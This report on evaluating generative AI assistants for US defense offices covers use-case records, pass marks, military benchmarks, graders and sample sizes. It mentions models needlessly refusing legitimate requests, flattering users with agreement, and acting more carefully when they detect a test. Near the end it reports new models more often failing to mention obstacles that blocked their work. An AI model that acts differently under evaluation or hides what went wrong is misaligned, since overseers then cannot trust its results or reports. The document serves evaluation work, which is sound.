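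The guidebook's reasons why AI is hard to test apply well to chat models. Their outputs are unpredictable, small changes in input can alter those outputs, and their configurations change quickly. The department concluded that such features make it hard to generalize from particular tests, which is a strong reason to define the use narrowly. But it left the problems specific to generative AI to future editions. The methods in the current edition center on machine-learning models that a team trains on its own datasets, and they suit a program that sorts images better than one that writes prose.

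The guidebook also relies on testers joining early in development. Pentagon testers cannot do this for Gemini as they could for a system built to order, but they can be present when an office writes its agent's instructions and chooses its documents. Those choices determine much of how well the agent performs its task.

Once a tester has a task and a concept of employment, they can choose measures. CDAO's April 2024 frameworks divide this work into four parts: the model, its integration with other systems, its human users, and operational testing. For an assistant that answers travel questions, a tester using the model framework would record which test questions represent the real ones, how to score the answers, and how much unusual wording lowers the score. A tester using the operational framework would record which staff will take part, what work they will be doing, and what result would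 count as success for their unit. The assistant could do well in model testing and badly in operational testing if real clerks leave out details that the test questions always included.

Both frameworks list what to consider in a test strategy for an "AI-enabled capability." They can be used only after someone has defined what the capability is for.

None of this guidance is binding, unlike the Department of Defense manual on operational testing, which excludes generative AI. The guides differ in how current they are:

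- **The frameworks.** CDAO still listed them on its resource page in July 2026, beside questions for managers such as whether they feed test results and changing mission needs back into their models.
- **The guidebook.** The department called it an initial release and does not appear to have published a second.
- **The toolkit.** CDAO promised regular updates, but the Responsible AI staff who would make them are few, as Oliverio reported.

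The toolkit's standing is also the least certain, because the January 2026 strategy changed what the department means by Responsible AI. According to GAO, the term now refers to using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications, with a model's "objectivity" as a primary criterion for buying it. The strategy does not seem to have withdrawn the toolkit, so an office can still use it, but may struggle to persuade a reluctant commander that current policy calls for its use.

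#### Task Force Lima and testers inside pilots

The guides don't specify who should do this writing. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* offers a good answer. The task force, which the deputy secretary of defense set up in August 2023 to study generative AI, recommended placing test and evaluation teams inside pilots, which are limited trials with real users. It also called for experiments to reveal the technology's limits before the department deployed it to everyone.

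An embedded tester sees new uses as they arise. If travel clerks start pasting medical receipts into the assistant, a tester who works beside them can write up the new use case that week, while a tester at headquarters may not hear of it until somebody complains.

The department followed this advice more fully on access than on testers. It had already been running experimental assistants called NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, which the task force wanted to expand so that staff would stop putting official data into public chatbots. But it then opened GenAI.mil to the whole workforce on a single day, and does not seem to have published what testers learned from the earlier trials. The rollout was partly in line with the advice, because the task force had also called for rapid pilots and quicker security authorizations.

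### The use-case record

An office can record all this on one page with nine entries. The table gives example entries for three uses of increasing difficulty: summarizing a supplied document, answering questions about regulations with citations, and drafting options for an operational plan. The details are invented, but a real record should be about as specific.

| Entry | Summary | Regulations | Plan options |
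|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Condense an inspection report | Answer a travel question | Propose three ways to move a battalion's supplies in a training exercise |
| User | Staff officer | Any traveler in the command | Trained logistics planner |
| Source material | One unclassified report of up to 40 pages | Current travel regulations only | Exercise order, road data and vehicle list |
| Output | One page listing every finding | A short answer and the paragraph that supports it | Three options with loads, timings and assumptions |
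| Who checks it | The officer, against the report | The traveler, who opens the cited paragraph | A second planner, who recalculates loads and timings |
| How an error would show | A later reader opens the original | The finance office rejects a claim | Trucks run short during the exercise |
| Worst credible consequence | A commander overlooks a safety defect for weeks | A traveler loses several hundred dollars | The exercise stalls for a day |
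| Can the office reverse the harm? | Only if someone finds the defect before an accident | Usually, by correcting the claim | Mostly, though the training time is gone |
| Prohibited extensions | Medical, legal or disciplinary files | Approving or refusing claims | Any real operation |

The entry for who checks the output needs the most care. "The user" is a weak entry when the user asked because she did not know the answer. The traveler in the table can check the output only because the assistant must cite a paragraph she can open, and she would lose that check if the citations were removed.

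A consequence is credible if something like it could happen in an ordinary year. One way to find a credible consequence is to ask what happened the last time a person made the same mistake. Offices that list every imaginable disaster will end up with the same entry for each use, and the record won't help them decide which uses to test hardest.

The page limit on inspection reports matters because a model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a request to a GenAI.mil agent exceeds that window, the user has to prompt it to continue, according to a 2026 assessment in DefenseScoop. A good result on 40-page reports is therefore weak evidence of how the model will perform on 400-page reports.

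The ban on real operations matters because nothing about the task itself would stop a planner from using the assistant for them. A planner who has found it helpful for exercise transport might reasonably try it on transport for a real operation. Michael said in June that the discussion of GenAI.mil concerned "the average employee" rather than warfighters in Central Command. He also said that every combatant command now had access to AI and that simple uses would grow into more demanding ones. As an example of what AI could do for warfighting, he described choosing the best time to strike a target that people had already selected.

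### From the consequence of error to a pass mark

The record contains most of what an office needs to set a pass mark. The office first defines a serious error for the use and decides how many such errors, T, it can tolerate each year after checking. If staff use the assistant for the task N times a year, a share e of its outputs contain a serious error, and the checker catches a share c of those errors, then about e × (1 − c) × N errors will get through each year. To keep that number at or below T, e must be no higher than T / (N × (1 − c)).

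Suppose staff ask 10,000 travel questions a year, and travelers catch 80% of wrong answers by opening the cited paragraph. The office thinks it could correct 100 bad claims a year. The highest acceptable error rate is then 100 / (10,000 × 0.2), or 5%. This is one way to set a standard of 190 correct answers out of 200, though passing would leave some doubt about the true error rate because 200 answers are only a sample.

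The same calculation gives very different marks for the other uses:

| Use | Uses a year (N) | Errors caught (c) | Uncaught errors tolerated a year (T) | Highest acceptable error rate (e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of an inspection report | 1,000 | 50% | 5 | 1% |
| Travel question with citation | 10,000 | 80% | 100 | 5% |
| Plan options, training exercise | 100 | 90% | 1 | 10% |
| Plan options, real operation | 100 | 90% | 0.01 | 0.1% |

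Summarizing is held to a stricter standard here than answering questions about regulations, although it is often treated as a safe, easy use of a chat model. A serious error in a summary is a missing or reversed finding. Readers can't detect an omission from the summary alone, and many will never open the original, so they may miss an important finding, such as one about brakes.

For plan options, a serious error is one that breaks a limit in the supplied material, such as an option that needs more trucks than the battalion owns. In an exercise, the office can accept a fairly high rate of these errors because a second planner recalculates everything and the worst outcome is a wasted day. In a real operation, an uncaught error might kill people, and the limit in the table is one such error in a hundred years. By the same arithmetic as the radar's 29 passes, showing that an assistant meets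 the 0.1% mark would take about 3,000 sets of options without a serious error, and an experienced planner would have to examine every set.

No office will do that. An office could instead change the use, for example by asking the assistant only to list questions that a human-written plan has left unanswered. Until then, the sensible entry for real operations is a prohibition. An option can also meet the limits and still be poor, so even for exercises the office would want a second requirement. For example, experienced planners who don't know which options came from the assistant might have to rate the assistant's options at least as highly as the staff's.

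These marks depend on guesses, and the least reliable is usually c, the share of wrong answers that travelers catch. If travelers catch 50% instead of 80%, the acceptable error rate falls from 5% to 2%. The catch rate may also fall as the assistant improves, because people who rarely find a mistake stop looking. Testers therefore need to measure it with real staff.

The catch rate, c, also varies by type of error. A traveler who opens a cited paragraph can see whether it supports the answer, but not whether the department withdrew it last year. For errors caused by outdated paragraphs, c is close to zero, and the acceptable rate would be 1% even if these errors used up the whole allowance of 100. The office should score these errors separately.

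A pass mark derived this way can be too strict, because people make mistakes as well. If the travel office's own clerks get 8% of questions wrong, a 5% limit would reject an assistant that gets 6% wrong, even though it would be an improvement. For harm that the office can reverse, "no worse than the clerks" is a defensible standard, and the office can find the clerks' error rate by giving them the test questions. But a clerk who is unsure can ask where the traveler is going or call a colleague, and different clerks make different mistakes. An assistant that gets a rule about rental cars wrong may repeat the error to every traveler who asks. The office should therefore check whether the errors cluster as well as how many there are.

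### New features make new use cases

If the department adds a feature six months after the travel assistant passes, someone has to decide whether the result still applies, and they can use the record to do so. A change that alters any entry creates a new use case, which needs a new pass mark. If a vendor replaces the model but every entry stays the same, the use case is unchanged, so the office repeats the same test.

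The first version could draw only on current regulations. With **web search**, the model can also draw on an outdated summary, a travelers' forum, or a page that an attacker wrote for it to find. It may answer unusual questions better, such as one about a hotel near a small base, but the traveler can rely less on checking the cited source because a web page may support a wrong answer.

Memory changes the source material less visibly. If a sergeant told the assistant in March that she was moving to a new base, it may still apply the rules for permanent moves to her business trip in June. A tester who starts every question in a fresh conversation would never see this error. The new use case needs test users with histories, some of them outdated, and an entry stating which earlier conversations the assistant may use.

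**The power to act** makes the largest difference. Suppose the assistant can now file the travel claim as well as explain the rules. Its output is then a claim in the finance system, and the traveler may never open the cited paragraph. If she stops checking altogether, c falls from 80% to zero, and the acceptable error rate falls from 5% to 1%. The consequences of an error may also be worse, which would lower the acceptable rate further. The office could restore part of the check by making the assistant show her the completed form and wait for her approval, but this would help only if she reads the form.

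In the 2026 assessment that DefenseScoop published, GenAI.mil's agents could draw on public sources and uploaded files but could not reach email or SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents. The assessment presented this as a shortcoming, and it is one for users, but for testers it also limits what can go wrong. If the department connects those systems, it will change the records of many agents on the same day.

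### Every use, groups of uses or general abilities

A record for each use is a good idea for one travel office, but testers working across the department have to choose how much of this detail they can manage. They can test every use, representative uses from each group, or the general abilities that many uses share.

Testing every use gives the most direct evidence. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2025), a university group that does research for the Pentagon, recommended private test data for each task, which would give an office results about its own work.

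There are too many uses to test each one. If a tester spent one day on each of the more than 100,000 agents that staff had built by June 2026, the work would take about 450 person-years. The operational test office would need ten years even if it assigned all 45 of its civilian and military posts to the work, and staff also use the models in ways for which nobody has built an agent. A rule that every use must be tested would probably lead staff to leave their uses off the list. Testers would then miss almost all unforeseen uses, because nobody would have reported them.

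Testing groups of uses costs far less than testing each use, but it works only if the groups are well chosen. The Mack Institute's *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* sorts military functions into mission and enterprise functions. That division suits buyers but is too coarse for testers, since a newsletter and a performance evaluation could both count as enterprise work. It is better to group uses whose records look alike, such as those where a user supplies one document, gets a summary and has time to compare the two. Testers can then examine the hardest use in each group, perhaps the one with the longest documents or the least experienced users.

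The weakness of this approach is that it assumes the other uses in a group behave like the one tested. Testers can check this assumption by testing a few more uses from the group, chosen at random, and seeing whether the results match. A new use, such as summarizing a medical file to decide a claim, can still end up in the wrong group unless someone compares the entries for consequence and prohibited extensions.

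Unlike the other approaches, testing general abilities, such as summarizing, citing sources or following instructions, doesn't require testers to know the uses in advance. They can run the same benchmarks on Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok within days of a new release. A model that often invents citations is a bad choice for any use that needs them, including uses nobody has thought of yet.

But a general score doesn't account for who uses the model, which documents they give it or how the output is checked. It is also a reliable guide only if the model's abilities combine as testers expect. A model that summarizes well and follows instructions well may still omit a finding when told to keep a summary to one page. The score covers an unforeseen use only to the extent that the use draws on tested abilities, and it doesn't show whether the use combines them in a new way.

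The department could test how well general scores predict performance on particular tasks. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center proposed dashboards that would compare broad evaluations with task-specific ones in defense settings. If models that rank highly on general tests also rank highly on travel questions, inspection summaries and exercise plans, testers could safely run fewer specific tests. If the rankings differ, the general tests are useful mainly for rejecting poor models.

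Until someone makes that comparison, groups of uses are probably the best basis for most testing. Testers can screen each new model with benchmarks before the group tests begin, and save tests of individual uses for the few in which an error could injure someone or end a career.

Even this combination would miss some unforeseen uses, so testers also need to look at what staff actually ask. A modest sample of requests will include the common uses but miss many rarer ones. A use that makes up one request in a thousand would account for 57,000 of the 57 million requests that staff had made by late May 2026, but a random sample of 1,000 requests would contain none of them about 37% of the time (0.999^1,000). A sample of 3,000 would miss the use about 5% of the time.

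Staff who dislike having their requests read may go back to the chatbots on their phones. One reservist told DefenseScoop that users should know their queries might not be private. Testers could reduce this problem by removing names before anyone reads the sample and by publishing the kinds of use they find. Meanwhile, the portal could list the uses that have passed a test, with a note asking staff to treat any other use as untested.

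## Measuring whether the answers are good enough

Once an office has defined a use and set a pass mark, someone has to ask the assistant questions and grade its answers. The office would save a lot of work if it could use an existing test.

### Published military test sets

Few proper benchmarking studies exist, according to *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Still, several groups have published military benchmarks since 2025, with tasks ranging from multiple-choice questions about the law to a planning problem that would take a human team a week or more.

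*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Language models drafted the questions from official texts, and people checked them. The models tested averaged between 81% and 95%, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, both now old, at the top. Newer models have little room to do better, so the test can no longer separate good ones. Some questions also look easy to guess. In one about an attack likely to kill 15 civilians, a model could reject both wrong options from their wording alone, because one forbids any civilian deaths whatever the circumstances and the other permits the attack without restriction.

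*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader set of 2,638 open questions and 973 multiple-choice ones, drawn from public US doctrine and ten years of official defense news. Models wrote the questions and reference answers from 1,200 passages, and GPT-5 filtered out those it rated unclear or unsupported. This method covers many topics with little human labor, but it means that models determine what counts as a right answer.

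The US Army War College tried something closer to a conversation. Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026), in *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, describe how eight faculty members gave four commercial models the oral exam that senior officers take, with impromptu follow-up questions. All four passed. On a scale where an A+ is 4.33, Claude averaged 3.98, ChatGPT and Grok 3.38, and Gemini 3.28. (The college called the pilot MilBench. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024) describes unrelated Army software with the same name.)

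ChatGPT passed even though it presented an outdated acquisition process as current and cited course materials that nobody had given it. The grading criteria are strategic thinking, communication and the use of course concepts, with no separate mark for false statements. A B+ may be a fair grade for a well-argued answer with one outdated fact, but a staff officer who copies that fact into a memo still gives its readers outdated information.

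The hardest of these tests, *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), covers mission analysis, the part of planning in which a staff reads all the orders and intelligence and defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 yes-or-no items for marking the briefs that models wrote in response. Most items are points that a sound brief should contain, and the rest are mistakes it should avoid. The best of twenty models, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of sixteen models, briefs included 58% of the points stated in a single document but only 33% of those that required a judgment no document stated.

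No human planners wrote briefs for comparison, so it is unclear whether 62% is far below what an experienced staff would score or fairly close to it. With only ten scenarios, the scores are also too uncertain to separate models that rank next to each other.

An office could use these results to reject a weak model, but none of them shows whether an assistant can answer a sergeant's question about rental cars.

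### The 2024 Scale AI contract

The Pentagon set out to build its own test sets in February 2024, when CDAO gave a one-year contract to Scale AI, a San Francisco company that prepares data for AI developers and tests their models. Scale AI promised benchmarks tailored to defense uses, such as organizing the findings of after-action reports, which units write to record what went well and badly.

DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing* describes a good plan. Defense staff would help write questions and reference answers, and several layers of reviewers would check them. Scale AI would keep the questions and answers from the models until the test. It would then publish the results on "model cards," short descriptions of where a model works well and where it probably fails. Eventually, models would alert officials when someone used them outside the areas tested.

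No test set, framework or model card from the contract seems to have been published. Ten months after the award, the CDAO task force on generative AI still listed "limited test and evaluation techniques" among the technology's problems, and its summary did not mention the contract. A Federation of American Scientists policy memo, *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, called the work a pilot and found that the department still lacked standard, enforceable benchmarks.

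The results may exist but not be public, since Boyce and colleagues describe the partnership as addressing classified internal applications. MA-Bench does not appear to come from the contract, though Scale AI employees led the work on it. The contract is not publicly known to have delivered anything an office could rely on today to test a travel assistant.

### Building a test set

The office will therefore have to write many of the tests itself. *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase, 2025), a Virginia Tech study for government buyers, recommends combining published benchmarks with tests of the buyer's specific use.

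The study also sorts purchases by how much the buyer can inspect. A buyer who buys a commercial model as is gets a "black box," without access to its training data, code or weights (the learned numbers that determine its output). An office using GenAI.mil is in roughly this position. It can change the requests, the documents and a few settings, and then examine the answers. Slides for the study by Lanus, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) list as a sponsor the Pentagon's operational test office, which left generative AI out of its manual.

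The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement standards, also has draft guidance on this, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (January 2026). The draft starts with the purpose of the evaluation, then covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. For the travel office, the purpose is to decide whether staff may rely on the assistant for travel questions.

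#### Sampling real questions

The best test questions are ones staff have already asked. The office can take last month's travel questions, remove the names and pick 200 at random. It should keep the spelling mistakes, abbreviations and missing details, because otherwise the test will measure how the assistant performs on tidier questions than staff actually write.

A random sample will contain few of the rare questions where an error is expensive, such as those about moving a family overseas. The office can include more of these and correct for it afterwards. Suppose 150 of the 200 questions are routine and 50 are about overseas moves, which make up only 2% of real requests. If the assistant gets 3% of the routine questions and 20% of the overseas ones wrong, the raw error rate is about 7%. Weighted by how often staff ask each kind, the error rate is 0.98 × 3% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 3.3%.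 The office should also report the 20%, because it matters much more than the average to someone planning an overseas move.

Some questions should be traps. O’Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, an article in the journal of the International Test and Evaluation Association, recommends including questions where:

- the right answer is "no";
- the user has assumed something false;
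- the wording turns on a term such as "except" or "other than";
- the documents do not contain the answer, so the assistant should say that it doesn't know.

Test questions that rest on a false assumption matter because vendors train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like agreement. For example, a traveler might ask how to claim an upgrade that she is not allowed. A model trained on such ratings may explain how to fill in the form instead of telling her that the rules do not allow it.

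The collection that the assistant searches should also contain traps, such as the obsolete, contradictory or irrelevant files that O'Brien suggests adding. The travel office could put last year's regulations beside the current ones and see which the assistant cites. The office should also include scanned pages, complicated tables and footnotes if staff use them, because a model that reads plain text well may misread a table.

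#### Writing reference answers

For each travel question, a specialist should write down the correct answer, every paragraph that could support it, any condition the answer must mention, and the edition of the regulations. A second specialist should answer the same question without seeing the first one's work. If they disagree, the question or the regulation may be unclear. If the regulation is unclear, the best answer might be to send the traveler to the finance office.

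Longer outputs need a checklist instead of a reference answer. For a summary, the specialists list each finding in the original report. For plan options, they can follow MA-Bench and split the requirements into items that a marker can answer yes or no. Under its rules, a directive to protect infrastructure and deter sabotage becomes two items, because a brief could cover one and omit the other.

Having specialists write the questions is slow and expensive, so organizations may want to use a model instead. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well this works. The researchers, who work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models, studied how often models refuse legitimate military requests. Army veterans wrote 221 realistic requests without AI help, and models then wrote 1,500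 variations on them.

Models ranked in much the same order on the veterans' requests and the model-written variations, with correlations above 0.9, but the share of requests they answered differed greatly. GPT-5.2 answered 4% of the veterans' requests and 16% of the variations, while Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 42% and 73%. This suggests that model-written questions can be good enough for comparing products, but are much riskier for deciding whether a product meets a pass mark, which depends on the rate itself.

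### What to count as an error

An office should count different kinds of error separately, because they have different causes and users catch them at different rates. The table gives examples for the three uses.

| Error | Inspection summary | Travel question | Exercise plan options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Reports that a vehicle passed when it failed | Gives the wrong meal allowance | Doubles the load a truck can carry |
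| Omission | Leaves out a failed brake test | Fails to mention that the trip needs prior approval | Ignores a closed bridge |
| False citation | Points to a page that lacks the finding | Cites a paragraph that is missing, outdated or irrelevant | Credits its own assumption to the exercise order |
| Needless refusal | Declines because the report mentions ammunition | Declines because the trip is to a war zone | Declines because the exercise includes an attack |

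Some common automatic measures cannot detect these errors reliably. Chandrasekaran and colleagues list several that score an answer by the words it shares with a reference text. If the reference is "The brakes on vehicle 12 did not pass inspection," and the assistant leaves out "not," its sentence still contains eight of the nine reference words and no others. It therefore gets a very high score despite making the dangerous mistake of reporting that the brakes passed.

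#### Omissions

Markers can miss omissions as easily as users can. In MA-Bench, a keyword search of the grader's explanations classed 60% of the missed points as outright omissions and under 2% as incorrect or unsupported content. The search could not classify another 28%, so the true shares are uncertain, but omissions were far more common. In one case, the documents named seven partner governments, but the model's brief mentioned only "willing regional partners," which reads well but is too vague to plan from.

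Length limits make scores harder to interpret. MA-Bench capped briefs at 3,000 words, about the length of a real one, and removing the cap raised GPT-6 Astra's score by almost 8 points on a 100-point scale. Models left out some material because they ran out of room. A one-page inspection summary has the same problem, so testers should apply the page limit that staff will use.

#### Refusals

Commercial models often refuse requests about violence, which is a problem for an army. In the tests by FitzGerald and colleagues, one model refused 98% of the veterans' requests. The veterans chose requests that models were likely to refuse, so this is not the rate staff would see on GenAI.mil. But the finding does show that refusals can be a severe problem in some kinds of work and go unnoticed in others.

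Refusals can also depend on a single word. Johns and colleagues found that some models declined questions about when troops may fire, apparently because terms like "engage" and "hostile intent" set off a safety filter. In MA-Bench, the vendor's content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs mid-sentence with no message explaining why, so a user might mistake such a brief for a finished one.

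Testers should distinguish a refusal from a blank response, an honest "I don't know" and a vague answer that avoids the question. When the documents contain no answer, "I don't know" is correct and should count as a success.

An office also has to look at errors and refusals together, because an assistant that refuses everything never makes a factual error. Suppose one assistant answers all 200 travel questions and gets 10 wrong, while another refuses 60 and gets 4 wrong. The second gets only 2.9% of its answers wrong, compared with 5% for the first, but it sends 60 people to the travel office. Which assistant is better depends on how busy the travel office is, and averaging the two measures would hide that tradeoff.

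### How many questions are enough

The arithmetic behind the radar's 29 passes can be approximated simply. If the assistant answers n independent questions without an error, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. For 300 correct answers, that limit is about 1%.

The table gives the exact number of answers needed for 95% confidence that the true error rate is below each mark from the previous section.

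| Highest acceptable error rate | Example use | Answers needed with no errors | Answers needed with one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Plan options, exercise | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | Travel question | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | Inspection summary | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | Plan options, real operation | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Even very low error rates matter on a portal as large as GenAI.mil. If each of the 1.7 million people who have used it asked one question a day, an error rate of 0.1% would produce 1,700 wrong answers daily. If only the roughly half-million near-daily users did so, the total would be about 500 a day.

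The same arithmetic applies to the travel assistant's score of 190 out of 200. Its observed error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 8%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, the office would need at least 196 correct answers. An office that can easily correct a bad travel claim might reasonably accept 190 anyway, provided it sets that threshold before the test.

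#### When questions are related

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. O'Brien warns that earlier questions can influence later answers, so testers should start a new conversation for each question unless they are testing long conversations. At the War College, Gemini's answers got worse 10 to 15 minutes into each session, which a test made of single questions would have missed.

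Results are also not independent when questions resemble each other. Suppose testers write 300 travel scenarios and word each ten ways, for 3,000 questions. If the assistant misapplies the rule in one scenario, it will probably get several of the ten wordings wrong. Statisticians measure this dependence with a correlation, which is 0 if the wordings fail independently and 1 if they always pass or fail together.

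With m wordings per scenario and a correlation of r, the effective number of trials is the number of questions divided by 1 + (m − 1) × r. If m is 10 and r is 0.5, 3,000 questions are equivalent to 3,000 / 5.5, or about 545, independent trials. If the assistant made no errors, the test would support an error rate below about 0.55%, instead of the 0.1% that 3,000 independent questions would support.

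More wordings would hardly help, because with this correlation the same 300 scenarios can give at most 600 effective trials, however many wordings each has. The office could get 600 by writing another 300 scenarios and wording each of the 600 once. Extra wordings are useful mainly for testing whether the assistant is sensitive to phrasing.

Boyce and colleagues reported that Claude's lead in the War College results was highly significant, with less than one chance in a thousand of arising by luck. The evidence is weaker than that probability suggests, because their analysis used individual grades for strategic thinking, communication and use of concepts, and several of these came from the same conversation. Claude did lead on every panel, so it may well be the best of the four models at this exam.

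NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) makes a related distinction between how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark and how well it would do on all similar questions. Estimates of the second are less certain, but they matter to a travel office because its staff will ask questions that are not in the test.

#### Repeating each question

An assistant can answer the same question differently each time, so testers should ask each question more than once. If an assistant gets a question wrong one time in five, it still has a 33% chance of answering it correctly five times in a row (0.8^5). Five runs will therefore reveal most such questions, but not all.

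Repeated runs of the same question are also related trials, so asking 200 questions five times each gives far less information than asking 1,000 separate questions once. To compare the assistant with the pass mark, the office can average its scores over the runs, which estimates how often a user would get a right answer on one attempt. The office should separately list the questions that the assistant answers correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others.

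O'Brien also describes a simple test of whether an assistant will abandon a correct answer, which is to reply "Are you sure?" A traveler who doubts an answer is quite likely to ask this. If the assistant changes correct answers as readily as wrong ones, asking again is not a useful check.

All these runs should use the settings that staff will have. Testers with direct access to a model can often lower its "temperature," which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. A lower temperature makes the results more consistent, but they may not match what the portal produces.

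### Who marks the answers

Running 200 travel questions five times each produces 1,000 answers. At three minutes per answer, a specialist needs 50 hours to mark them for a single product. Many evaluators therefore use a grader model, which compares each answer with the reference answer and flags the bad ones.

O'Brien thinks using a model to grade answers may be suitable for simple questions with one correct answer, but prefers a jury of human experts for summaries and other tasks that need judgment. The available evidence mostly fits this advice. When FitzGerald and colleagues had three grader models sort responses into refusals, evasions and other categories, the graders agreed with one another at least 98.6% of the time. This doesn't show that the graders were accurate, since three models can make the same mistake, and the researchers had not yet checked them against a set of responses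 labeled by people.

Planning is harder to grade, even for people. In MA-Bench, four qualified planners graded the same 190 items and split two against two on 26 of them. The grader model agreed with the majority on 78% of the other 164, and it agreed with individual planners about as well as the planners agreed with each other.

#### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

An office can correct for a grader's errors if it knows how common they are. Suppose a grader flags 80% of wrong answers (its sensitivity) and passes 97% of right ones (its specificity). It flags 6% of the travel assistant's answers. If the true error rate is p, wrong answers contribute 0.80 × p to the flagged share and right answers contribute 0.03 × (1 − p). Setting the total equal to 0.06 and solving for p gives 0.03 / 0.77, or about 3.9%.

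In 1,000 answers, the grader would flag about 60 as wrong, but about 29 of those would be right, and it would miss about 8 errors. The assistant's raw error rate would therefore be about 6%, which is above a 5% limit, while the corrected rate would be about 3.9%, which is within it.

The correction depends heavily on the specificity. If the grader passed 99% of right answers instead of 97%, the estimate would rise to 6.3%. If it passed only 95%, the estimate would fall to 1.3%. To measure the specificity, specialists have to mark a large sample of answers. If the grader wrongly flags 3 out of 100 right answers, its true false alarm rate could be from about 0.6% to 8.5%. At the upper end, false alarms alone would more than account for the 6% of answers it flagged.

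The figures published for MA-Bench imply that, on the points a brief should contain, the grader caught about 84% of the failures that the planners identified but also failed about 20% of the items that they had passed. That is tolerable for ranking models that miss half the points, but the grader would be useless for checking a 1% limit on failures because it would fail about a fifth of a perfect assistant's work.

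The grader was least reliable at identifying critical mistakes. In the sample the planners marked, it reported a critical mistake in 45% of the cases it checked, while a majority of the planners found one in only 9%. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the gap to confusingly worded items, 13 of which they corrected before grading the models. Still, their finding that every brief contains several mistakes, about two of them critical, deserves less confidence than their finding about omissions.

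The best approach for the travel office is probably to divide the work between a grader model and specialists. The grader marks all 1,000 answers, and the specialists read the 60 it flags plus a random 200 of the other 940. The specialists then read 260 answers instead of 1,000, and the office relies much less on an assumed specificity. On average, the sample of 200 would contain only one or two of the errors the grader missed, so the office should have more of the unflagged answers read when an error could hurt someone.

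The specialists should not know which product wrote an answer. All the War College examiners knew they were grading AI, and Boyce and colleagues recommend anonymous transcripts for future rounds. AI graders can also favor models from their own vendor. In MA-Bench this effect was at most 3 points on a 100-point scale, but an office comparing ChatGPT with Gemini could avoid it by using a grader from another company.

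### How a good score can mislead

An assistant can pass a carefully graded test and still perform poorly once deployed. The cause may be the test questions or how the model responds to being tested.

#### Leaked questions

A model that has trained on a published benchmark and its answers will score higher than its ability warrants. Private questions avoid this problem, but they may later become public. MA-Bench tested its models before any of its documents or marking items were on the public internet, so none of the models could have memorized them. All of this material has since been released for others to use, and future models may train on it, so a high score in 2027 will be harder to interpret than one from 2026.

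An office can check whether test questions have leaked into an assistant's training data by writing new questions of similar difficulty. If the assistant gets 95% of 200 old questions right but only 85% of 200 new ones, the gap is more than three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The new questions might still be harder than intended, so the office should have a few specialists answer both sets. It should also make sure the vendor cannot train on the test requests.

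#### Tasks unlike the work

A model that knows doctrine may still be unable to apply it. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division spent a year putting language models trained on military doctrine into its staff sections. The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, concluded that the models were "not good for developing course of action" because they do not really understand three-dimensional space. This is one officer's judgment of one set of models, but multiple-choice questions about doctrine would not have revealed the problem.

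Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *WARBENCH* that existing military benchmarks systematically overestimate models. They think most benchmarks ignore strict legal limits and do not test how models handle the confused and incomplete information of real combat, among other faults. Office work also involves incomplete information, as when a user forgets to say where she is traveling.

Test sets also cover some military jobs and not others. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) compared a small military model with GPT-5 on several military test sets, but its developers were still preparing sets for combat medics and for vehicle and aircraft mechanics. A model's average score on the jobs that have tests is weak evidence of how well it would do on the rest.

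A test that doesn't resemble the real work can also make an assistant look worse than it is. Staff who mostly ask for help with award citations may never see the refusals that FitzGerald and colleagues measured. The most direct remedy is to compare test scores with results from real work. Suppose the assistant scores 96% on the test, but specialists check a random sample of last month's real answers and find 88% correct. The office should trust the 88% and find out what the test left out.

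#### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a radar, a language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. Test questions often look artificial, with neat wording, complete information and a list of options. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects these signs, its score will be too high.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was under evaluation, according to excerpts from its system card (the report on risks and test results that a vendor publishes with a model) in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). A good result from such a model in an obvious test is weaker evidence than the same result from a model that cannot tell it is being tested, although the finding does not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves worse in real use.

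Testers can make a test harder for the model to recognize by using real requests with their original mistakes, sending them from ordinary accounts and avoiding phrases like "test question." They can also give the model the same 200 problems twice, once as a formal exam and once as everyday messages. A clearly better score on the exam version would suggest that the exam overstates everyday performance, either because the model recognized the exam or because the exam's wording was clearer.

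OpenAI also found a fault that most question sets would miss. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But on two of the tests, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

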